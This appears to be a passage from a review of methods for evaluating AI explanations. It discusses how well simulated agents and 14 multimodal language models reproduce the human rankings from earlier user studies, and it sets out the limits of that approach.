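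A good score for the agent doesn't guarantee that people will benefit. Unlike people, the agent doesn't get bored or skip text, and it has none of the biases that affect human decisions. The method also ignores visual presentation, so it would miss any difference between Spillner and colleagues' bar charts and written descriptions if their content was identical. The researchers recommend considering only statistically significant differences between agents, and they intend the method to guide human studies rather than replace them.

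### Language models in place of participants

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 multimodal language models, which take in both text and images, on adapted versions of five human studies. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Two of the studies were Warren and colleagues' experiment on the drink-driving app and Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study. The other three were about improving a medical model, acting on advice after a loan refusal, and choosing films.

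The researchers checked whether the language models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did, because they did not expect the models to match people's scores. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.65 across all models and studies. For Chen and colleagues' income task, the average was 0.67, and all 14 models had a positive correlation.

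Those figures are less impressive than they look because the income task compared only three conditions. Of the six possible orders, one gives a correlation of 1, two give 0.5 and the other three give negative correlations, so a random order has a positive correlation half the time. Only four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, while nine scored 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions. The models also resemble one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 14 independent tests.

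The human ranking can itself be uncertain. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, only the difference between the first and last of the three displays was significant, yet eight language models reproduced the full ranking. Some of that agreement may be with differences that arose by chance. The published intervals don't account for this because they were calculated as if the human ranking were fixed.

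Kenny and colleagues use a pair of badly adjusted thermometers to explain when a language model will get the order right. If both read five degrees too high, they still show which room is warmer. The order is correct as long as their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. Suppose people are right 76% of the time with an explanation and 75% without one. A language model that overestimates both figures by ten points will rank them correctly, but one that overestimates the first by ten points and the second by twelve will reverse them.

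The meta-analyses found differences of about one point between explanations and predictions alone, so language models are least dependable for this comparison. The income task didn't test this comparison, because its control condition had no AI advice. Explanations also have little room to improve a language model's answers when the model is already accurate without help. This happened in a version of the study that used biographies, and the researchers left that version out of their main analysis.

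The researchers recommend about 100 simulated responses per condition as a starting point. More responses make a language model's ranking more stable but no closer to the human one. They present the method as a complement to human studies. It could help a designer discard a clearly confusing display before recruiting anyone, but testing whether an explanation beats the prediction alone still requires human participants.
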